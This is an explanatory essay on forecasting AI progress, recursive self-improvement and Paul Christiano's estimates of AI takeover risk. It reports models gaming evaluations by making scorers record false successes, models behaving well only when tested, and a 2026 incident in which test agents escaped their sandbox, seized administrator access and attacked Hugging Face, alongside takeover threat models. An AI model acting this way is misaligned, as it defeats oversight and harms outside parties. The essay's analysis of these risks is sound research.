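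There are good reasons not to halve the doubling time yet. The 3.6-month figure already reflects some of the faster progress, so halving it would count part of the acceleration twice. METR itself warned that Anthropic's index uses easily checked tasks, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before the speed-up may have been unusually slow. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for part of the period. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but a company can spend more on other things, such as staff and experiments.

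The strongest reply is that outsiders see only released models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. He thinks the data from Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

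### What the calculation leaves out

The formula requires a target time horizon, and nobody has measured what horizon would make AI dangerous or able to replace researchers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that people took METR's first study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, although the study provides little evidence about AGI. A wrong target can move the date either way, but by less than one might expect. Raising the target from a working month to a working year adds 14 months at a four-month doubling time, and raising it again to ten working years adds about 13 more.

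The error could be larger if task length is the wrong thing to measure. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If the judgement needed for such work improves more slowly than coding, a model could reach a time horizon of a working year and still be unable to run a research project. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available scale of AI capability has equal steps. Going from one hour to two may be a bigger or smaller improvement than going from one month to two, so even a perfectly straight line on METR's chart does not show that ability is growing steadily.

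#### Reliability

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar. A company would not leave an important task to a system that fails half the time, unless it could easily check the results and try again. Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success therefore delays the date by two doublings, or about 6, 8 or 14 months at the three doubling times in the table. METR has found similar trends at 50% and 80%, so it expects similar trends at higher success rates, but it has too few suitable tasks to measure a 99% horizon.

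#### Too few long tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people 16 hours or longer. With so few long tasks, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was wide, from about 5 hours to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months from February 2026, it would reach a working month in about 20 months from the low end of that interval, or in just over 5 months from the high end. The date could move either way, but the starting point for Mythos Preview is "at least" 16 hours, which leaves more room for an earlier date than a later one.

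#### Cheating

Models sometimes cheat, for example by making the scoring program record a success without doing the task. METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of the three figures robust. At a four-month doubling time, going from the lowest figure to the highest would take at least 18 months.

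When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a success makes the date too early if the model could not have completed the task honestly, while counting it as a failure may make the date too late, because the model might have been able to do so.

#### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them and that none require working with other agents. He also criticises the human sample as small and biased. METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, who know less about the task than an established employee would, and says their times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. These problems make the horizon too long as a measure of real work, so the calculated date is too early.

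Naam tries to estimate the error from data OpenAI and Google published about their own research. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. A constant 33-fold gap would delay any given horizon by five doublings, or about 20 months if horizons double every four months. Adding the eight months for 80% reliability would move the date for a horizon of one working month from spring 2027 to late summer 2029.

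Naam thinks the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. OpenAI's figures seem at first to contradict him. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve to these four percentages, with each group of tasks placed at the midpoint of its time range, gives the following rough horizons.

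| Horizon on OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The agents became much better at long tasks while remaining unreliable at fairly short ones. At these rates, the 50% horizon would reach a working month in the spring of 2029, and the 80% horizon only after 2040. The curves are fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons lie far below the shortest tasks used here. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress. Even so, these data suggest a much later date for reliable AI than for AI that often fails.

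METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to areas other than software, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A date calculated for software engineering may therefore be years too early for other work.

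### From a trend to an Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project, as quoted by Witkin, has called METR's benchmark the best "currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The group uses it to forecast when its Automated Coder milestone will arrive. Its model does the same basic calculation but replaces several fixed numbers with estimates that can vary.

The forecaster has to estimate the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. The forecaster can set it far above the length of the tasks engineers usually do, because METR's tasks are tidier than work inside a company. The estimate is given as a range because it relies on a guess about how benchmark results carry over to that work.

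The doubling time can also change. If the skills needed for a year-long project are nearly the same as those for a six-month one, later doublings may come faster. If the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. The model also allows for slower growth in computing power or research staff, which would make later doublings take longer.

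Coding uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up programming, indicates how far a company is from an Automated Coder. It also affects the pace of progress, because faster programmers can run more experiments. Coding uplift is easy to overestimate. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence and estimated that the company's overall progress had only doubled. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, however quickly they write the code.

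OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. The question is close to the definition of an Automated Coder, which a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep. The two differ, since a research team does more than write software and three months is a short time, but the answer suggests that OpenAI was still some distance from having an Automated Coder.

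Revenue provides a check on the benchmarks, because customers pay for AI that is useful in their own messy work. A forecaster can extrapolate revenue in the same way as a time horizon. If revenue triples every year, it grows tenfold in about two years, so someone who thinks an Automated Coder would earn a company ten times its present revenue gets a date about two years away. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and the supply of chips, and customers may take years to adopt a system that already works.

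The group runs its model many times, each time drawing new values from the forecaster's ranges. One run might combine a short required horizon with a fast doubling time and reach the Automated Coder in 2027, while another takes until the 2040s. The median of all the runs is the model's forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland get different medians from the same model because they give it different ranges. They then adjust the result by judgement for whatever they think the model leaves out.

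## Whether AI that improves AI would shorten the remaining time

Extending METR's trend gives no estimate of the time between an AI that can do a programmer's job and a superintelligence. Forecasters who expect that time to be short usually assume a feedback loop like the one Good described, in which each improved AI speeds up the next round of research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that *AI 2027* rests on this assumption. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* makes the more extreme claim that hundreds of millions of AGIs could achieve a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

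Without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, superintelligence could arrive many years after AI research is automated. The hypothetical forecaster from the earlier sections expects AI that can automate AI research by the end of 2033 and superintelligence by the end of 2035. The two-year gap depends on how strong she thinks the loop will be. The loop matters less for Barnett's deadline, which is the date a company first trains a model able to automate AI research. Partial automation can bring that date forward, but feedback after the date cannot change it.

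### A simple model

Suppose that AI capability depends on all the research that anyone has done so far:

capability = (cumulative research)^r

Capability here means roughly how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do. The exponent r measures how strongly research increases capability. If r is 1, doubling the total amount of research doubles capability. If r is lower, capability less than doubles, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

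Once AI does all the research, the amount done each month is proportional to capability. Each doubling of capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the AI doing the work is twice as productive. Therefore:

next doubling time = present doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

In the table, the first doubling takes six months. The last column assumes that AI takes over research at the end of 2033 and that superintelligence requires ten further doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, though nobody knows how many it would really require.

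| r | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 20 months | August 2035 |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years | End of 2038 |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years | 2060 |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. In this model, the explosion that Good thought was certain happens only if r is above 1. The top row cannot continue indefinitely, since it implies infinitely many doublings in under 21 months. At some point physical limits must push r below 1.

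The length of the first doubling matters too, and a sudden increase in the number of researchers would shorten it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the increase could be. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

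The claim in *From AGI to Superintelligence* depends on an increase of this kind. In that paper, a decade of progress means at least a 100,000-fold improvement, or about 17 doublings. Even with r = 2, the 17 doublings fit into a year only if the first takes three and a half months or less.

### Estimates of r

Chan and colleagues use estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from historical data on three subfields of AI research. The central values range from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. However, the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1.

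Chan and colleagues calculate from the averages of these estimates that the pace of progress could increase tenfold in about a year and a half after full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They start from the recent rate of progress, at which better software has halved the compute needed for training every 4.5 months, and each further halving takes 76% as long as the one before.

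Their model has an extra parameter, λ, for how much a larger workforce speeds up discovery. They set λ to 1.4, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes discovery about 2.6 times as fast. This seems high, because they also warn that more researchers may duplicate one another's work. If r stays the same but λ is lowered to 1, as in the simple model, the wait for a tenfold speed-up lengthens to about two years. If λ is 0.5, the wait is nearly four years.

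The historical data also come from years when companies were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from computing power. That would make the estimates of r too high. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill measure research labour by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

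Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a value of 1 for the same quantity in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They take the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind it, including chips as well as people, to have each roughly tripled every year. In the simple model, a value of 1 would leave the pace of progress unchanged after full automation. None of these central estimates implies a slowdown, but the intervals are too wide to rule one out.

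### Computing power, experiments and hardware

In the simple model, research requires only thought. Real AI research also needs chips, and making more takes years of manufacturing and construction. Both papers therefore focus on a software feedback loop, in which a company improves its algorithms, code and training data while its stock of chips stays roughly fixed. The company can use a better model for research almost immediately.

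Even then, researchers have to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into final training runs. If ideas have to be tested at close to the scale of the largest models, millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do so. Nobody has the data to say how much this would reduce the need for large experiments.

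A large training run can last three months or more, which is at least as long as the third doubling in the top row of the table. Companies can avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would make training 1.8 times as efficient overall, and even unlimited improvement to it would at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". It would bring superintelligence somewhat closer, but progress would then slow to the pace of the process that AI cannot improve.

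*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that can pick only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had made 82 improvements that sped up training 33-fold. The agents started from a version that people had already heavily optimised. The Decoder reports that six AI models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000, made only small contributions. The contest may understate what agents can do in a company, where fewer people have searched for easy improvements, but it is a reasonable test of whether agents can keep making progress after the easy improvements run out.

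In a slower feedback loop, better AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data to improve AI further. This loop could relieve the shortage of computing power, but it depends on electricity, investors and public consent. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Evidence from inside the companies

Benchmarks of a model's abilities cannot show how much it is speeding up its developer's research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that people need evidence from within the companies to judge that. The companies have published a good deal of this evidence, nearly all of it based on their own measurements.

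Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that its Claude models "lead", completing the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The second figure is more relevant to a feedback loop, since a company can automate nearly all its coding and still depend on people to decide what to build. But the 26% could consist largely of work that was never limiting the pace of progress.

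In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (Engadget, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI calculated this figure by dividing the agents' total running time into eight-hour days, so a day spent on a useless experiment counts as much as a day that produces a discovery.

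Spending better shows how much the researchers value the agents. According to a chart described by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher used about $150 of AI a day in July and roughly $600 by late August, at the prices customers pay. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI does not pay those prices, and the increase measures use, not results. Naam's comparison of benchmark scores with OpenAI's own research tasks, discussed in the previous section, suggests that the agents are much less reliable on real work than their scores imply.

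The most striking results are in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with computer-checkable proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors. These results show that AI can make discoveries in at least one field. They are weaker evidence that AI can improve AI in a loop, because a model can practise mathematics by making many attempts and learning from the ones that a program verifies. A company can check just as easily whether a change speeds up training, but not whether a new line of research will prove important in two years.

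For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first in "narrow" capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, than in the broad ones that most economic work requires. A feedback loop limited to narrow capabilities might not produce superintelligence, but it could still produce a model that Barnett would call catastrophically dangerous.

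### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Faster AI progress does not prove that AI is speeding up its own development. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. This acceleration need not have come from AI doing research. It roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning at the leading companies. Estimates of a recent acceleration can also depend heavily on when the analyst assumes it began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports Anthropic's estimates of progress up to Mythos Preview, which show a speed-up of 1.9 times if the faster trend begins with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times if it begins with Opus 4.6, released a few months later.

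AI's help also does not necessarily make progress accelerate indefinitely. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. If AI is mostly responsible for that doubling but its contribution stops growing, the company will keep the faster pace without speeding up further. Cunningham and colleagues look for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps increasing the rate of progress without any growth in staff or computing power. This requires each improvement in AI to raise research productivity enough to make the next improvement come sooner.

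They calculate the necessary increase from three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per unit of capability) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1

They measure capability in points on Epoch's index, set the first to 1, and estimate the third at 6.5. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, the gain Anthropic's staff reported in a survey about Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger.

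An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI had contributed nothing during the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain came during the last eight, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. But the authors consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, and faster engineers do not increase research effort by the same proportion, because labour is only one input. The survey was also about a different model from the one whose score they use. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

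Researchers also disagree about how much faster staff must work to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that it would take about ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that staff working about 5 times as fast would be enough. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at about 8. METR later found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which favours the lower figures because there is no good evidence that its staff had become 40 times as productive, as Anthropic's estimate would require.

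### What researchers expect

The paper by Chan and colleagues has 22 authors, including Hinton, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They agree that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but think that newer systems are probably approaching it. They expect much more automation of AI research within a few years and say that governments should take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. The paper is notable because people building these systems and people warning against them signed the same assessment. It relies partly on the companies' figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

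*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with a wider range of researchers. The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25 for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI recursively improving itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned computing power as a limit and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and many of them expected having good ideas to be harder to automate.

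Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One former company researcher attributed the difference to seeing objections fail year after year from the inside. Others pointed out that people who already expect automated research are more likely to join these companies, which also want to impress investors. Field and colleagues did not sample at random. They found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme, so the proportion who were worried may not represent the whole field. The interviews also predate most of the automation the companies reported in 2026.

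Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. If companies do keep these models internal, outsiders who track released models will notice an acceleration late. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve, partly so that officials can detect the start of an intelligence explosion.

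### The effect on the time to respond

AI that improves AI might also help people respond, since it could do alignment research and speed up the work of government. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI admits it does not yet "know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Chan and colleagues add that people who do less of the research may lose the ability to spot faults, and that a misaligned system could tamper with its successors. Some remedies also require physical work that AI cannot easily speed up. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient.

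If lead times stay as they are, what a government can still do after AI takes over research depends heavily on the strength of the loop. A law proposed the day that happens, moving at the pace of the EU's AI Act, would take five and a quarter years to become enforceable. On the central estimate by Chan and colleagues, AI progress would have become ten times faster almost four years before then. With a weaker loop (r = 0.7) and a first doubling of six months, capability would have doubled only five times by the time the law was enforceable, and each further doubling would take more than two years.

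## How a probability of losing control is attached to a date

To turn a date for superintelligence into a date for losing control of it, a forecaster has to judge how likely such systems are to act against people, how likely they are to succeed, and how soon. Paul Christiano has made the most detailed public attempt. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and helped invent a training method that made ChatGPT possible. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, but he gives his estimates as a private citizen. He has no history of predicting imminent disaster. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) calls him "a longstanding believer" that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

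### Christiano's claims

Christiano made his case in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto in November 2026. He defines an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", as people do today, and Donald Trump would be no more able to stop them than an ordinary person would be to stop the US military. The definition does not require anyone to die, but Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would, either during the takeover or soon afterwards if humans could not keep their environment habitable.

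Besides the "high risk" of a takeover within three years, he told the audience that there was "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". The following night he gave the nearer window as six to 18 months, BetaKit reports. If people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he said, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the real chance is much lower, because he does not expect development to go that fast, but he considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses. He also said that nobody could calculate a figure from a quantitative model or from comparable past events, so any number is "an expression of someone's subjective opinion".

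Retellings of Christiano's coin-flip estimate change its condition. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, gives 50% as the risk without "significant additional precautions". EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives a similar figure for a three-year period in which AI companies take no proactive steps. In the lecture, Christiano gave no period for the coin flip itself and tied it to the fastest and easiest development possible. A company that kept its present safeguards and added none would meet Wiblin's condition, but not necessarily Christiano's.

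### Why an AI might try

Companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning, so if a model can score well by cheating, training strengthens the cheating. Developers can penalise the cheating they catch, but a model can avoid the penalty either by working honestly or by cheating in ways they miss, and both earn the same score. Christiano writes in an August essay, *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), that the evidence of the last few years has made undetected cheating look more likely.

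He then extends this to much more capable systems, which could cheat without a penalty by escaping human control. The developer would try to detect the escape, regain control and retrain the model, so a model that had learned to avoid penalties would have a reason to prevent all three. He thinks very powerful and widely used systems could probably prevent them permanently.

Christiano also considers a model with ambitious long-term goals of its own. He does not think today's models have such goals, since they focus on their current task and would take over only if that helped with it. But models already detect when people are testing them. A model whose goal was for companies to use it as widely as possible would behave perfectly in every test. It would therefore look better aligned than a model that cheats, and further training might make it more capable without correcting its goals.

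He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman. The figure is this high partly because he expects the methods to fail together. For example, if three safeguards each have a 30% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is less than 3%. If they all fail from the same cause, such as a model too clever for its overseers, that chance is 30%, and adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would not reduce it.

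### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*. According to Infobae, Christiano said the agents were cheating to get a good score and ended up with administrator access to the OpenAI system running the evaluation.

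Christiano argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. According to the summary published with the lectures, two escalations were missing: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they had no ambition to take over completely. In *Returning to ARC* he had already written that "nothing interesting or conceptually surprising" separates such a model from one that would try to take over the US government, which would simply be smarter.

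The incident is good evidence that agents can cause serious harm in pursuit of a score and can work together in large numbers. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because OpenAI was testing these agents on hacking. An agent whose job is to plan a delivery route may be much less likely to attack anything. People regained control, so the incident was at most a "bounded" loss of control on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

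Christiano's larger claim is that humanity might not recover from a similar incident involving a far more capable model. thezvi, who shares much of his concern, suspects that many people do not believe this, and lists several ways such an incident could end better. The AI might stop once it got its reward, it might hold back because of the risks, or people might notice before the damage was irreversible. A single case involving agents not capable enough to test the claim does not rule out any of these outcomes.

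### Why it could be soon

Christiano's date is near because he expects a feedback loop in which AI improves AI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (Christiano, 2026), published in September, he wrote that full automation of AI research could easily take from several months to several years. He thought that algorithms could progress more within six months of full automation than they had in the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

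Christiano's scenario, in which nine years of progress take six months, is much faster than the central estimate by Chan and colleagues. If the efficiency of algorithms has tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, nine years of progress amount to about 14 doublings. On Chan and colleagues' figures, these would take about 18 months after full automation. That is still very short, and Christiano claimed only that six months was possible, but the extra year matters a great deal to someone estimating the risk for the next 12 months.

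By November he had become more confident that progress would accelerate. In the second lecture he put the probability of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from 50% two months earlier, though he had low confidence in the data. As one reason, he argued that AI's advances in mathematics in October had surpassed those of the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way, while conceding that it is "messier" and depends more on computing power. He also cited METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems now completed around 40% of those jobs acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier.

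A takeover attempt would also have to succeed. Christiano expects superhuman systems to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design. Shutting these systems down would require many people to agree, and they could interfere with those people's efforts. Anyone who switched off their own systems would also fall behind rivals who did not.

He doubts that companies could simply slow down once they saw trouble, because someone might steal the models or the methods for building them and carry on. In *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is his main reason for wanting companies to stop improving their algorithms now, while they fix their security. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gives no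 single current alignment approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution during the acceleration.

### Multiplying uncertain steps

Christiano does not calculate his numbers from this argument, but an invented example shows how someone could. Suppose a forecaster divides a takeover within three years into four steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. The middle column shows her best guesses, and the columns on either side show each guess 15 percentage points lower or higher.

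| Step | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates nearly all AI research within two years | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Superintelligence follows by the end of the third year | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| It pursues goals that conflict with human control | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| It takes over in that time despite people's efforts | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| **Takeover within three years** | **4%** | **13%** | **31%** |

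The highest total is eight times the lowest, and nobody has the evidence to say which column is right. Informed people often disagree by more than 15 percentage points about a single step. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that the difference is not huge, but if their other estimates were the same, Kokotajlo's total would be more than two and a half times Erdil's.

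How the forecaster divides the problem also affects the answer. If she splits the last step into three and gives each part an 80% chance, the step falls from 60% to 51%, even though she has learned nothing. Her chain also describes only one route to losing control. Adding a separate 5% chance of a takeover by many weaker systems, without any superintelligence, would raise her middle total from 13% to about 17%.

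In the November interview, Christiano estimated "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He described the risk of a takeover in that year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and as significantly more than 10% if developers proceed at full speed, without precautions that would slow them down much.

These figures are at least compatible. If the arrival of superintelligence within the year had a 50% chance of leading to a takeover that same year, the risk at full speed would be about 17%. A 40% chance that developers slow down enough to prevent a takeover would reduce the overall risk to 10%. The 50% and 40% are invented, and other pairs would fit just as well.

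### Christiano's figures over time

Over the years, Christiano has given probabilities for different events under different conditions. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 15% chance of advanced AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. On the episode's page, *Paul Christiano*, Patel called these "relatively modest timelines". The table lists Christiano's separate figures for takeover and similar outcomes.

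| Date | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Takeover, with many or most humans dead | None given | None | 10–20% |
| Spring 2023 | "Doom" | Shortly after human-level AI | Human-level AI exists | Perhaps 50% |
| August 2026 | Takeover | None given | None | Similar to 20–30% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | None | 4% |
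| September 2026 | The same | Three years | None | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover | None of its own | Fastest, easiest development | About 50% |
| November 2026 | Takeover | One year | None | "More like" 10% than 1% |

Both 2023 figures come from one interview on the Bankless podcast. Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported the 10–20% and Fortune (2023) reported the 50%, so readers could have formed very different ideas of what he believed depending on which article they read. The 50% estimate of November 2026 was therefore not a new number for him, although the condition attached to it was new.

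His estimate of the total risk, with no deadline, seems to have risen only modestly between 2023 and August 2026, but the timing changed much more. In September he put the risk within three years at 15%, which is between half and three quarters of the total he had given a month earlier. In 2023 he had given 15% as the probability that advanced AI would merely arrive by 2030.

#### What 4% and 15% imply

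In the September figures, the yearly risk of losing control rises. A constant risk of 4% a year would give a total risk of 11.5% over three years (1 − 0.96³). To reach 15% after a first year at 4%, the risk in the second and third years must average about 5.9%. For example, it could rise to 5.2% in the second year and 6.6% in the third.

A rising risk fits his argument, since AI that can automate research is more likely to exist in 2029 than in 2027. It also means that his one-year figure should not be repeated for later years, so the November remark about 10% cannot be turned into a three-year figure without further assumptions. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the three-year total would be 27%. If only the first year's risk had risen since September, the total would be about 20%.

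Christiano stressed that the September numbers were subjective too. The calculation shows what his figures imply, but the difference between 11.5% and 15% may be smaller than his own uncertainty.

#### A change of mind or a choice of words

In the interview, Christiano said that two developments in the previous two months had been "large updates" for him, and that the most obvious error in his past predictions was underestimating how fast AI would advance. If his risk estimates rose in proportion to his probability of sustained acceleration, which went from a half to two thirds, they would increase by a third, to about 5% for one year and 20% for three. That is a smaller increase than someone might infer from reading "15% within three years" in September and "high risk" in November.

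Another remark suggests a larger increase. Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada. For AI to overtake it, the chance that AI kills a typical listener would have to be at least 20%, because a quarter of the remaining 80%, or 20%, would die of cancer. If a takeover had a 50% chance of killing that person, the lifetime risk of takeover would be about 40%, higher than the 20–30% he gave in August. He may have meant the remark less literally, or been counting accidents that fall short of a takeover.

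Much of the apparent change could still be in the wording. "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" fits 4%, because 4% is four times 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He used the phrase "meaningful risk" for the near term both in September, when he put it at 4%, and in November. Whether a risk is "high" also depends on what is at stake. Most people would call a 15% chance of a plane crashing high.

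His position may also have affected his tone. One commenter on the September statement said he had softened it because he was becoming a director, while another found it stark compared with his earlier writing. He may have held the same belief when he gave a plainer lecture two months later. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that urgency helps some AI safety organisations raise money, but considered it cynical to treat that as the full explanation.

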